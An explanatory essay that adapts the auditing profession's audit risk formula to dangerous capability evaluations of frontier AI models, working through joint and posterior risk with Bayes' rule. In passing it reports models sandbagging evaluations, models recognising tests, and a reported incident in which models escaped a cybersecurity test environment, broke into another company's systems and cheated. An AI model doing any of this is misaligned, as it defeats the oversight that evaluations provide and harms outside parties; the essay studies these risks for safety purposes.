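# Using the audit risk model to state what dangerous capability evaluations may miss

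## What are the audit risk model and a dangerous capability evaluation?

In a financial audit, an independent accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. The audit risk model is a formula that auditors have used for more than forty years to reason about one kind of wrong opinion, in which the accounts contain a serious misstatement and the auditor passes them anyway. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as making a biological weapon. Developers run these evaluations on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, to help decide whether and how to release them. Developers can also wrongly conclude from an evaluation that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Writers on AI have borrowed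 other ideas from auditing but apparently not this formula, so its use on AI models needs to be tested on its merits.

### Why auditors cannot check everything

Audit sampling probably dates back to the Industrial Revolution, when, according to Briner's *Audit Sampling*, corporate transactions became too numerous for auditors to examine every one. An audit also has to finish at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time, because accounts become less useful to readers as time passes. Managers may withhold records, deliberately or by oversight. Fraud may rest on forged documents, which auditors are not specially trained to recognise, and auditors have no legal power of search. For these reasons, *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), requires "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, and states that auditors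 cannot reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to zero.

The auditor looks only for material misstatements. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require, and it may come from a mistake or from fraud. Under IFAC's test, it is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The same sum may be material for one company and trivial for another. Materiality also depends on more than size. PCAOB's *AU Section 312*, a US standard no longer in force, counts a small illegal payment as material if there is a reasonable possibility that it will lead to a material liability or loss of revenue.

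The auditor has to look harder when smaller errors would matter. Suppose that errors totalling $100,000 would distort the company's reported income, while it would take $200,000 to distort its balance sheet. The auditor has to plan around the lower figure, because an audit designed to catch only errors totalling $200,000 or more could miss errors large enough to distort income.

### The component risks

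The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of companies listed in the United States. Its current standard on audit risk, *AS 1101* (2010), defines the term as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain a material misstatement. The definition excludes false alarms over sound accounts, because the extra work that follows an alarm would ordinarily correct the mistake.

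The other definitions apply to an "assertion", a single claim in the accounts, such as that the goods listed as stock exist. Inherent risk is how susceptible an assertion is to a material misstatement, before taking the company's own controls into account. This risk is higher for some assertions than others. For example, complex calculations go wrong more often than simple ones, and cash is more likely to be stolen than coal.

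Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks, such as second signatures and bank reconciliations, will neither prevent such a misstatement nor detect it in time. These checks are called internal controls. An auditor who wants to rely on them, and so set control risk below its maximum, has to test them first. Even the best controls leave some risk, because staff can make mistakes or collude, and managers can override the controls.

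Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a material misstatement. It depends on how effective the procedures are and how carefully the auditor applies them. Sampling risk is the part that comes from examining a sample instead of the whole, and nonsampling risk is the part that comes from any other cause, such as choosing an unsuitable procedure.

Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company and exist whether or not it is audited. The auditor can assess them but can change only detection risk, and so uses the formula to work out how low detection risk must be.

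### The formula and why auditors solve it backwards

The multiplication appears in an appendix to PCAOB's *AU Section 350*, an older US standard on audit sampling:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is audit risk, IR is inherent risk and CR is control risk. AP and TD divide detection risk between two kinds of audit work. Analytical procedures compare a figure with what the auditor would expect, such as the wage bill given the number of employees. Tests of details check individual items against invoices, contracts or other records. AP is the risk that analytical procedures, along with any other relevant tests, miss a material misstatement that the company's controls have already missed. TD is the risk that the tests of details then miss it as well.

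Each factor concerns only the misstatements that got past the stage before, so the factors multiply. *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984) draws the process as a ladder, with an inherent risk of 25 percent, a control risk of 30 percent, a 40 percent chance that analytical procedures miss an error, and a 25 percent chance that tests of details miss it too. Of every 10,000 such accounts, 2,500 would have a material error to begin with. Controls miss 750 of these, analytical procedures miss 300 of the 750, and tests of details miss 75 of the 300. Audit risk is then 75 in 10,000, or 0.75 percent.

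In planning, auditors run the calculation the other way. They first decide how much audit risk they will accept and then solve for the last factor:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

In the appendix's worked example, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent and sets inherent risk at its maximum, 100 percent. The auditor believes that controls would catch a material misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 50 percent. Analytical procedures are given a 30 percent chance of missing what the controls let through. The product of the last three risks is 0.15, and 0.05 divided by 0.15 is 0.33. A test of details with a one-in-three chance of missing a material misstatement is good enough here, because the controls and analytical procedures would be expected to catch 85 percent of such misstatements first.

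With weak controls and no useful analytical procedures, the same 5 percent target leaves the tests of details almost nothing to spare. The appendix sets out the range, always for an audit risk of 5 percent and an inherent risk of 100 percent:

| Control risk | AP = 10% | AP = 30% | AP = 50% | AP = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no test | no test | no test | 50% |
| 30% | no test | 55% | 33% | 16% |
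| 50% | no test | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

The percentages in the body of the table are the allowable values of TD. "No test" marks the cases where the other factors alone bring audit risk down to 5 percent or less, so the planned test of details may be unnecessary. A lower TD requires a larger sample, so the auditor has the most items to check in the bottom right-hand corner.

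Auditors solve the formula backward because, at the planning stage, they have chosen the target and assessed the company's risks, but still have to decide how much testing to do. They use the result to plan that testing. Leslie argued that the formula does not correctly measure how likely a material error is after the tests have found nothing, and preferred a version that calculates this probability.

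In the same appendix, the PCAOB warns against treating the model as a complete formula, because factors it leaves out may also affect the component risks. The model is an aid that some auditors find useful in planning. Its inputs are the auditor's own judgments, which the table's headings label as subjective. According to a footnote, the model also assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible because of the audit firm's quality controls, so the calculation would not show that an auditor had chosen the wrong procedure.

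### How the formula changed

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which then wrote the US standards, published the formula in an appendix to its *Audit sampling* (1981), known as SAS 39. Leslie traced the formula's origin to an earlier statement, SAP 54. The 1981 version left out inherent risk and multiplied only control risk and the two detection factors. According to a footnote, inherent risk was difficult and potentially costly to quantify, so the model "implicitly set" it "conservatively at one", although experience showed it to be substantially lower. In effect, the auditor planned as though every account would contain a material misstatement if the company had no controls.

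Two years later, AICPA's *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983), or SAS 47, made inherent risk a separate factor. Auditors could still set it at the maximum if assessing it was not worth the effort. Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of 5 percent and places no reliance on controls or analytical procedures. Under SAS 39, the tests of details could have at most a 5 percent chance of missing a material misstatement. If the auditor judges inherent risk to be 25 percent, SAS 47 allows a 20 percent chance, and so a smaller sample. Leslie, who sat on the institute's task force, reported that some members expected auditors under competitive pressure to use a low inherent risk as a reason to do less work. The assessment does invite optimism, because it rests on judgment and a low figure saves money. Leslie shared some of the members' worry but still thought that auditors had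 to face the question of inherent risk.

Later standard-setters kept the model's components but defined the relationship between them less precisely. AICPA's *SAS No. 107* replaced SAS 47, and the PCAOB introduced AS 1101 for listed companies in 2010. AS 1101 describes audit risk as "a function of" the risk of material misstatement (inherent and control risk taken together) and detection risk. IFAC uses the same wording, as does ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), a standard for auditors in Singapore. Under this wording, audit risk depends on its components, but not necessarily as their product.

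However, the appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the successor to AU 350, still has the multiplication formula, the worked example and the warning. IFAC also allows auditors to use a mathematical model to arrive at an acceptable detection risk, but holds that assessing risk is a matter of professional judgment rather than precise measurement. Anyone who uses the formula outside auditing is therefore borrowing an optional planning aid that the profession does not treat as a settled law.

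### What a dangerous capability evaluation is

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how AI developers look for dangerous abilities. Developers typically test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research and development on its own. The Forum calls a structured test in one of these domains an evaluation, and a set of evaluations together with the analysis of their results an assessment.

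The tests differ considerably in cost and in the strength of the evidence they give. The cheapest approach compares a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe to release. Another approach tests for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts believe attackers are held back by lacking. For example, if novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory technique, evaluators test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. The most direct approach simulates a large part of the attack. Some novices attempt the steps with the model and others without it, and evaluators measure how much the model raises the success rate.

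*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), frames dangerous capability in terms of what a model enables a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. A good score on a hard task is therefore not in itself a dangerous capability. A state laboratory and an untrained individual have very different skills and resources, so help that is decisive for one may be worthless to the other.

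That is why developers write down thresholds in advance. A threshold is a level of ability that would bring intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A typical one is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Its wording matters as much as the materiality line does in an audit. CSIS reports a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with nonexperts who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. Models from about the same period could therefore cross a threshold for written plans but not one for finished laboratory work.

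A clean result places the model below the threshold. Developers use it to argue that the risk is acceptably low even without safeguards, and so to release the model without the special protections that their published safety frameworks would otherwise require. If the model reaches the threshold, some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If the evaluation misses an ability, the developer misjudges the model and may also leave out the protections that the ability would have triggered.

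Evaluators, like auditors, see only part of what they judge. No safe test can fully reproduce a classified network, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis, and the test environments used instead carry risks of their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

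Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous ability from being used: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and limiting access. They do not remove the ability, and a refusal can look like inability. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises evaluators to distinguish what a model cannot do from what it declines to do.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, more time, added tools or further training. Results vary substantially with all of these. If evaluators get less out of a model than a determined user would, the model looks weaker than it is. This difference is called the elicitation gap.

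A model sandbags when it strategically does worse on a test than it could. To do this selectively, it must be able to tell a test from ordinary use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international expert review, reports that some models can now tell the difference and can change their behaviour in response. Recognising a test is not itself sandbagging, since a model may still do its best.

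## What do the three components mean for an AI model?

Accounting rules specify how a company must report its stock and debts, so an auditor knows in advance what counts as a material misstatement. Nobody has written equivalent rules for AI models. Anyone applying the audit formula to an AI model must therefore first define the event whose probability they want to know, because inherent risk, control risk and detection risk have no definite meaning until that event is defined.

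### Defining the event

To estimate the probability that a model is hazardous, an evaluator first has to define the hazard, because "this model is dangerous" is too vague to have a probability. The definition has to name an ability, an actor who would use it, a threshold above which the help is too great, and a deployment, meaning who can use the model and on what terms. For example, the hazard might be that, during its first six months on public release, the model gives people with undergraduate training in biology enough help to double their chance of completing a certain laboratory procedure, compared with using the internet alone. Each part of the definition affects the probability. Far fewer potential misusers can use a model open to twenty vetted testers than one open to the public.

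In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) proposes a similar test for the safety claims that developers publish. Readers can assess a claim only if they can identify its subject, scope, threat, threshold, supporting evidence and the decision that follows from it. The first four define an event, and the evidence and decision matter only once that event is defined.

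Developers' own thresholds include some of the details an evaluator needs to estimate a probability. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how Google's AI laboratory manages severe risks from its models. Its main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies an actor (one with low to medium resources), a comparison (the same scenario without generative AI) and a scale of harm ("severe"). The threshold for cyberattacks specifies no actor, so two evaluators could reach very different probabilities if one assumed a teenager and the other an intelligence service. The threshold for automated AI research is easier to check, because a model reaches it if it can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

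### The components as conditional probabilities

With the event settled, each component of the audit formula has a counterpart:

| Component | In an audit | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk (IR) | The chance of a material misstatement, before counting the company's controls | The chance that the model has the ability above the threshold, before counting any safeguard |
| Control risk (CR) | The chance that the controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement | The chance, given the ability, that safeguards fail to keep it from being used |
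| Detection risk (DR) | The chance that the auditor's procedures miss what the controls let through | The chance, given a hazard that safeguards do not stop, that the evaluations fail to reveal it |

In symbols, let A mean that the model has the ability, F that the safeguards fail, and M that the evaluations miss the hazard. The vertical bar means "given":

IR × CR × DR = P(A) × P(F | A) × P(M | A and F) = P(A and F and M)

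The multiplication follows from the chain rule of probability, so accounting practice isn't needed to justify it. The rule holds for any three events, independent or not, provided that each factor is the probability of its event given the earlier ones. Finding numbers that meet this condition is the hard part.

As an invented example, suppose inherent risk (IR) is 20 percent, control risk (CR) is 50 percent and detection risk (DR) is 30 percent. Of 1,000 models, 200 would have the dangerous capability. Safeguards would fail for 100 of those, and evaluations would miss 30 of the 100. The joint risk, the chance that a hazard exists and evaluators miss it, is therefore 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent.

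A developer can estimate IR from the abilities of earlier models and how fast those abilities have grown. Google DeepMind considers factors such as a new model version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks when deciding whether it needs a full assessment. The same information could support an estimate of IR. If the last model in a series fell just short of the threshold and its successor does far better on general benchmarks, IR should be high before anyone runs a dangerous capability test. The estimate will still depend largely on judgment, because developers have too few models near any one threshold to count how often such models cross it.

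The estimate of IR must also exclude the result of the evaluation. If a developer lowers IR because the model passed, and then multiplies it by the chance that the evaluation was wrong, they count the same result twice.

Testers can gather evidence about CR by attacking the safeguards, measuring how often a protected model refuses harmful requests and how well it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals. CR also has to cover theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Google DeepMind warns that people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards. If a developer publishes the weights, the filters and monitoring on its own service don't protect copies that other people run, so CR may be close to 1.

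To estimate DR, evaluators have to test their own evaluations, for example by planting an ability and checking whether they find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models but could not do so reliably. Such an exercise gives more evidence about DR for the kinds of concealment the first team built than for other kinds.

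Developers can also lower DR by leaving a margin for error. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones and looks more closely at any model that reaches them. A model may then still get this scrutiny even if an evaluation slightly underestimates its capabilities. The margin also causes more false alarms, which the formula does not include.

### Published uses of the formula

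No one appears to have published an application of the audit risk formula to dangerous capability evaluations, so the mapping in the table is an untested proposal. The nearest legal use is in the European Union's rules for auditing very large online platforms, which define audit risk as the risk of a wrong opinion or conclusion about a platform's compliance, taking inherent, control and detection risks into account. Those auditors judge whether a company met an obligation and do not have to find the limits of what a model can do.

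Within AI research, the closest work to detection risk is *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), which presents a theoretical model of how testing can give early warning as dangerous abilities grow. Other work borrows different parts of auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades audits by how much confidence they provide. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes, among other things, that auditors check whether dangerous capability evaluations reflect real behaviour and whether filters reliably block harmful outputs under attack. The first check would produce evidence about DR and the second about CR, although the proposal does not frame them in those terms. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) calls for auditors to quantify the risk attached to each audit criterion, and leaves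 to future work what they could learn from finance and other established fields.

### When release rests on inability alone

Some releases depend entirely on evaluations finding no dangerous ability. These releases assume that if a model does not show an ability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm with that ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this an inability argument. A developer can instead argue that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful action (an alignment argument).

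Google DeepMind accepts inability arguments. Under its framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms in question. The developer does not have to show that any safeguard works, so CR is 1 and the joint risk becomes IR × DR. With the invented figures above, the joint risk doubles from 3 to 6 percent.

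The 50 percent figure for CR does not apply to a model whose dangerous ability was missed. The developer measured it on an earlier model, which had full safeguards because its evaluation revealed the ability. When an evaluation misses the ability, the developer does not add those safeguards, and the formula is supposed to count these unprotected models.

A model that passes may still have some protection. Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, and a model with general refusal training may turn down a dangerous request that evaluators wrongly thought it could not fulfil. But auditors may not set control risk below its maximum until they have tested the controls, and the same rule makes sense here. A developer that has not tested its safeguards against the ability in question has no basis for a CR below 1.

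### Audit risk and residual risk

For AI models, "audit risk" and "residual risk" need to mean different things, although some introductions to auditing treat them as synonyms. Audit risk is the risk of a wrong verdict, while residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place, which is also how Google DeepMind uses the term.

Either the risk of a wrong verdict or the residual risk can be high when the other is not. Suppose evaluators find that a model can help novices make a weapon, and the developer releases it with filters that determined users sometimes bypass. The verdict is right, but the residual risk may be large. If evaluators instead wrongly pass a model and the developer releases it without filters, the public faces the full hazard. Google DeepMind's framework would not require a residual risk assessment in that case, because it requires one only for models that reach a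 threshold.

Google DeepMind and auditors use the term "inherent risk" differently. An auditor estimates inherent risk to decide how much testing to do. Google DeepMind first identifies the risks that a model might pose and then carries out an "inherent risk assessment" of what the model could do without safeguards. Dangerous capability evaluations are central to this assessment. After applying any safeguards, Google DeepMind assesses the residual risk and decides whether to accept it. A probability taken from its inherent risk assessment would already include the test results, so using it as IR would count those results twice. Google DeepMind's process also has no separate step for the chance that the tests are wrong. It allows for that chance through alert thresholds and cautious test design, but does not state it as a quantity.

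Residual risk in the framework is also broader than CR. Once an evaluation has confirmed the ability, CR is the chance that the safeguards fail. When Google DeepMind judges residual risk, it may also consider how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other companies' models can do. If a rival's public model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That may be a fair reason to release a model, but it does not make the safeguards less likely to fail. A developer can therefore find the residual risk acceptable while CR is high.

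### Preventive and detective controls

Auditors distinguish preventive controls, which stop errors from occurring, from detective controls, which find them afterwards. Leslie illustrated preventive controls with a financial firm that holds billions of dollars in securities. The securities would soon disappear if the firm left them on tables in the general office, so it needs a vault and armed guards. A maker of two-ton concrete supports would waste money on the same precautions. A bank reconciliation, in which staff compare the company's cash records with the bank's, is a detective control.

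For an AI model, filtering the training data is a preventive control. A developer who removes texts on weapon-making before training hopes that the model will never acquire the ability. Misuse monitoring is a detective control. The developer looks for signs that someone is using the model to cause harm, and can then close the account. This helps only if it happens in time, for example before the user has copied a full set of instructions.

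A control's place in the formula depends on whether it changes what the model can do. Leslie combined preventive controls with inherent risk into a "prior probability of error" and kept detective controls as a separate factor. Data filtering fits this treatment and belongs in IR, because it affects whether the model has a dangerous ability. Refusal training and input filters also prevent harm, but they only restrict how the ability is used, so they belong in CR with monitoring. Alignment training, which Google DeepMind lists among its safeguards against harm by the model itself, also belongs in CR to the extent that it changes a model's tendencies without changing its abilities.

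Counting a measure in both IR and CR makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model trained on unfiltered data would have a 40 percent chance of having the ability, and filtering halves that chance, so IR is 20 percent. A developer who also lists filtering among the safeguards, and lowers CR because of it, counts it twice. Leslie saw the same danger in auditing and argued that combining preventive controls with inherent risk protects against it.

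### Where the analogy with accounting is weak

An accounting control guards against false figures in the accounts, whereas an AI safeguard guards against someone using one of the model's abilities. If a filter fails, the developer's claim about what the model can do is no less true. A closer counterpart to an accounting control would be a check on the claim itself, such as a second team reviewing the test records. By the same reasoning, a developer's evaluations of its own model look more like internal controls than like an independent audit.

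The mapping nevertheless counts every evaluation under detection risk, whoever runs it, because the aim is to find the chance that a hazard reached the public unnoticed. If an outside body tests the model after the developer, DR splits into two factors, much as it does in an audit between analytical procedures and tests of details. The second factor is the chance that the outside body misses a hazard the developer has already missed.

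Accountants have faced a similar problem in giving assurance on matters other than past financial results, such as sustainability reports. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's general standard for this work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), uses "engagement risk" as the counterpart of audit risk and describes it with the same three components. It does not multiply them, and it notes that some may be absent or insignificant in a particular case. For example, control risk may be more useful when the information concerns an organisation's performance than when it concerns whether a control works or a physical condition exists.

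That caveat applies directly to AI, because a claim that safeguards will hold is a claim about whether a control works, while a claim that a model lacks an ability is closer to a report on a physical condition than to one on a company's performance. Like IFAC in its audit standard, the IAASB leaves the assessment of these risks to professional judgment. ISAE 3000 therefore supports separating the components, with reservations about control risk, but it does not support multiplying them together.

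A financial audit also differs in timing, because it looks back on a period that has ended. The PCAOB makes control risk depend on how well controls are designed and operated, and by the time of the audit, the auditor can examine a record of their operation. Before a model's release, a developer can have testers try its safeguards, but it has not yet monitored the public using that model. CR is therefore partly a forecast. It may fall as the developer fixes weaknesses, or rise as attackers share new jailbreaks. Google DeepMind accordingly provides for updating its residual risk assessments after release. Any figure for CR needs a stated period, which is why the sample definition of the hazard covered only the first six months.

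Accounts also have a reporting standard, which gives auditors and companies a shared reference point. The IAASB warns that without suitable criteria any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by counting resolved complaints and another by counting repeat purchases.

Brown (2026), of the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that ISAE 3000 gives AI auditors a sound structure but that they lack the criteria to use with it. Brown notes that in the European audits of online platforms, auditors could readily check whether a platform had followed its own procedures. But to judge how the platform's algorithms behaved, each audit firm had to develop criteria from the law and add its own tests of what was sufficient. Brown adds that materiality has no settled meaning for systems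 whose outputs vary between runs.

Developers' frameworks have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on how well they defined the level of risk the company would tolerate, and all scored below 25 percent. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Google DeepMind's framework has one weapons threshold for "severe" harm and a lower one for harm that is "significant but not severe". A member of the research organisation GovAI points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework does not explain how to tell the two apart in practice.

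Outside standards do not yet provide a shared definition of the event. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most AI risk management standards date from before frontier AI, and the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Two developers could therefore both report an IR of 10 percent for help with biological weapons while assuming different actors, different baselines and different scales of harm. Readers could compare the figures only if each developer published its full definition of the event.

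## How likely is a hazard once the evaluation has found none?

Multiplying IR, CR and DR gives the joint risk, the chance that a model is hazardous and its evaluation misses the hazard. A developer can use this figure before testing begins, for example to estimate how many hazardous models a testing programme will miss over several years. When deciding whether to release a model after a clean result, the developer needs the posterior risk, the probability that this particular model is hazardous despite that result. The posterior risk can be several times the joint risk.

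### From joint risk to posterior risk

Suppose a release rests on inability alone, so CR is 1 and the prior hazard probability, r = IR × CR, equals IR. In this invented example, r is 0.6, DR is 0.2, and the evaluation never flags a safe model. Of 100 such models, 60 are hazardous. The evaluation detects 48 of them and misses 12, and it passes all 40 safe models. The joint risk is 12 percent, because 12 of the original 100 models are hazardous and pass. Once a model has passed, the developer knows it is one of the 52 that did, and 12 of those, or 23 percent, are hazardous.

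Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

Posterior risk = (r × DR) / (r × DR + 1 − r)

The posterior risk is the joint risk divided by the chance of a clean result, which is the proportion of models that pass. The two risks are nearly equal when nearly all models pass, but the posterior risk is much higher than the joint risk when the evaluation catches many models.

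The joint risk and the posterior risk can move in opposite directions. Suppose that r rises to 0.9 for the next generation of models, while better testing halves DR to 0.1. The joint risk that a model is hazardous and passes falls from 12 to 9 percent, but the posterior risk that a passing model is hazardous rises from 23 to 47 percent. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, noted that the two measures have "no necessary correlation" and considered the posterior more appropriate for auditors.

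### Leslie's figures

Leslie had made the same criticism of the American audit formula ten years earlier, with figures. Leslie kept the control and detection risks of the ladder example (0.30, 0.40 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.03), varied the inherent risk, and compared the joint risk with the posterior:

| Inherent risk | Joint risk | Posterior risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.0150 | 0.0291 |
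| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0826 |
| 0.90 | 0.0270 | 0.2126 |
| 0.99 | 0.0297 | 0.7481 |
| 1.00 | 0.0300 | 1.0000 |

At an inherent risk of 0.25, the difference between the posterior and the joint risk hardly matters. At 0.90, the posterior is almost eight times the joint risk. In the last row, the auditor is certain that the accounts contain a material error, so an audit that finds nothing must have missed it, yet multiplying the risks still gives only 3 percent.

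The table also undercuts the claim in SAS 39, the 1981 standard, that setting inherent risk at one was conservative. Setting it at one gives a risk of 3 percent in every row, but the true posterior is below 3 percent only when inherent risk is about one half or less.

An auditor who plans with the joint formula instead of the posterior formula also does too little work. Suppose inherent risk is 0.75 and the auditor wants a final risk of 3 percent. The joint formula allows the tests of details a 33 percent chance of missing a material error, while the posterior formula allows less than 9 percent, which requires a sample more than twice as large.

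### Hazards that a safeguard would have stopped

The denominator in Leslie's posterior formula is the joint risk plus 1 − IR, the chance that there was never an error. Unlike the denominator above, it leaves out errors that the company's controls caught. Leslie reasoned that the auditor would investigate what the staff responsible for those controls had found. An auditor who still knows of no material error can therefore rule those cases out.

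In *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, given at the same symposium, Kinney (1984) argued that a more complete calculation would restore the cases in which a control corrects an error. The auditor may then examine sound accounts and pass them, so those accounts belong among the clean results. Including them lowers the posterior in the first row of the table from 0.0099 to 0.0080.

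The corresponding cases in AI are models that have the dangerous ability but whose safeguards would hold. Whether they belong in the denominator depends on how evaluators test. Suppose IR is 0.9, CR is 0.5 and DR is 0.2. Of 1,000 models, 900 have the ability. Safeguards would fail for 450 of these, and the evaluation misses 90 of those 450. Safeguards would hold for the other 450, and the remaining 100 models lack the ability.

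If evaluators test the models with safeguards switched on, the 450 well-protected models also pass, bringing the total to 640, of which 90, or 14 percent, are live hazards. If evaluators switch the safeguards off, they find the ability in most of the protected models too. Assuming they miss the same 20 percent, only 280 models pass, and 32 percent of those are live hazards. Leslie's denominator would give 47 percent, but it applies only if the developer identifies every case in which a safeguard held. An auditor can look for such cases in a company's records, but a developer has no comparable record before release.

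The lowest of these percentages is low because many models pass despite having a dangerous ability, which their safeguards hold back. It doesn't reflect a better test, and it stays low only as long as those safeguards hold. When a release is justified only by the model's inability, the developer counts on no safeguards, so no models fall into this group and the calculations give the same percentage. The examples below return to that case.

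### False alarms

An evaluation can also flag a model that is safe. It might do so because the test measures an easier skill than the one that matters, and the model has only the easier skill. Let f be the false alarm rate, the proportion of safe models that the evaluation flags. Safe models then pass at a rate of 1 − f, and the formula becomes:

Posterior risk = (r × DR) / (r × DR + (1 − r) × (1 − f))

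False alarms raise the posterior because they remove safe models from the group that passes. Kinney assumed that analytical procedures wrongly reject sound accounts 5 percent of the time and that tests of details do so 10 percent of the time. With those rates, Leslie's posterior rises from 0.0099 to 0.0116. In the invented case with r at 0.6 and DR at 0.2, a false alarm rate of 10 percent raises the posterior from 23 to 25 percent.

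If follow-up testing clears a safe model that the evaluation flagged, that model counts as a clean result, so f should include only the false alarms that remain after follow-up. However, follow-up may also lead evaluators to dismiss a true finding, which raises DR.

A high false alarm rate can make a clean result worthless. If f is 0.8 and DR is 0.2, the evaluation passes a fifth of the safe models and a fifth of the hazardous ones, so the posterior equals the prior, 60 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from AI models. If a procedure succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of acceptable ones, its failure shows nothing. In one of Kaur's illustrations, the procedure succeeds 90 percent of the time against dangerous models and 85 percent against acceptable ones. Five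 independent clean runs then give slightly less evidence than a single clean run of a procedure whose rates are 90 and 10 percent.

It helps here to use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

Posterior odds = prior odds × DR / (1 − f)

The last term is a ratio that statisticians call a Bayes factor. It measures the strength of a clean result separately from anyone's prior opinion. *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) shows how an auditor can use one. In its example, an auditor wants to know whether more than 3 percent of a company's purchase orders carry an incorrect signature. The auditor has assessed inherent and control risk as medium and treats this as equivalent to having already seen 33 correct orders, which gives a prior probability of 64.5 percent that the error rate is within the limit. After the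 auditor checks 99 orders and finds no errors, the probability rises to 98.3 percent. The Bayes factor in favour of the error rate being within the limit is about 31.

Derks and colleagues add that analysts often report the Bayes factor alone because prior odds can be hard to define. AI developers could do the same. If a developer published its estimates of DR and f, readers who disagreed about r could work out their own posterior.

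### The same test on more capable models

When general abilities improve from one model to the next, r should rise for most dangerous abilities. A developer may still run the same evaluation on each new model and treat each clean result as equally reassuring. The table shows what happens if DR stays at 0.2 and there are no false alarms. The last two columns give the DR a developer would need for a joint risk or a posterior risk of 5 percent.

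| r | Joint risk | Posterior risk | DR for 5% joint risk | DR for 5% posterior risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.056 | 0.006 |

The test is the same in every row, so a clean result always divides the odds of a hazard by five. At r = 0.6, the odds fall from 3:2 to about 3:10. At r = 0.9, they fall from 9:1 to 9:5, so the model is still more likely than not to be hazardous.

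To find the detection risk that a target requires, a developer can rearrange the formula. For a target posterior p, with no false alarms:

DR = p × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − p))

To keep the posterior at 5 percent as r rises from 0.6 to 0.9, DR has to fall from 0.035 to 0.006, which means the evaluation must become six times less likely to miss a hazard. Under the joint formula, DR only has to fall from 0.083 to 0.056, which might seem achievable with a few more tests. A developer who met that target at r = 0.9 would report a risk of 5 percent, but one in three of the models that passed would be hazardous.

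An evaluation can therefore lose much of its value without any fault in its design. A result that justified releasing a weak model may not justify releasing a stronger one, even if both get the same score. Kaur likewise argues that how strong a developer's evidence must be depends on the prior odds and how much harm a miss would do.

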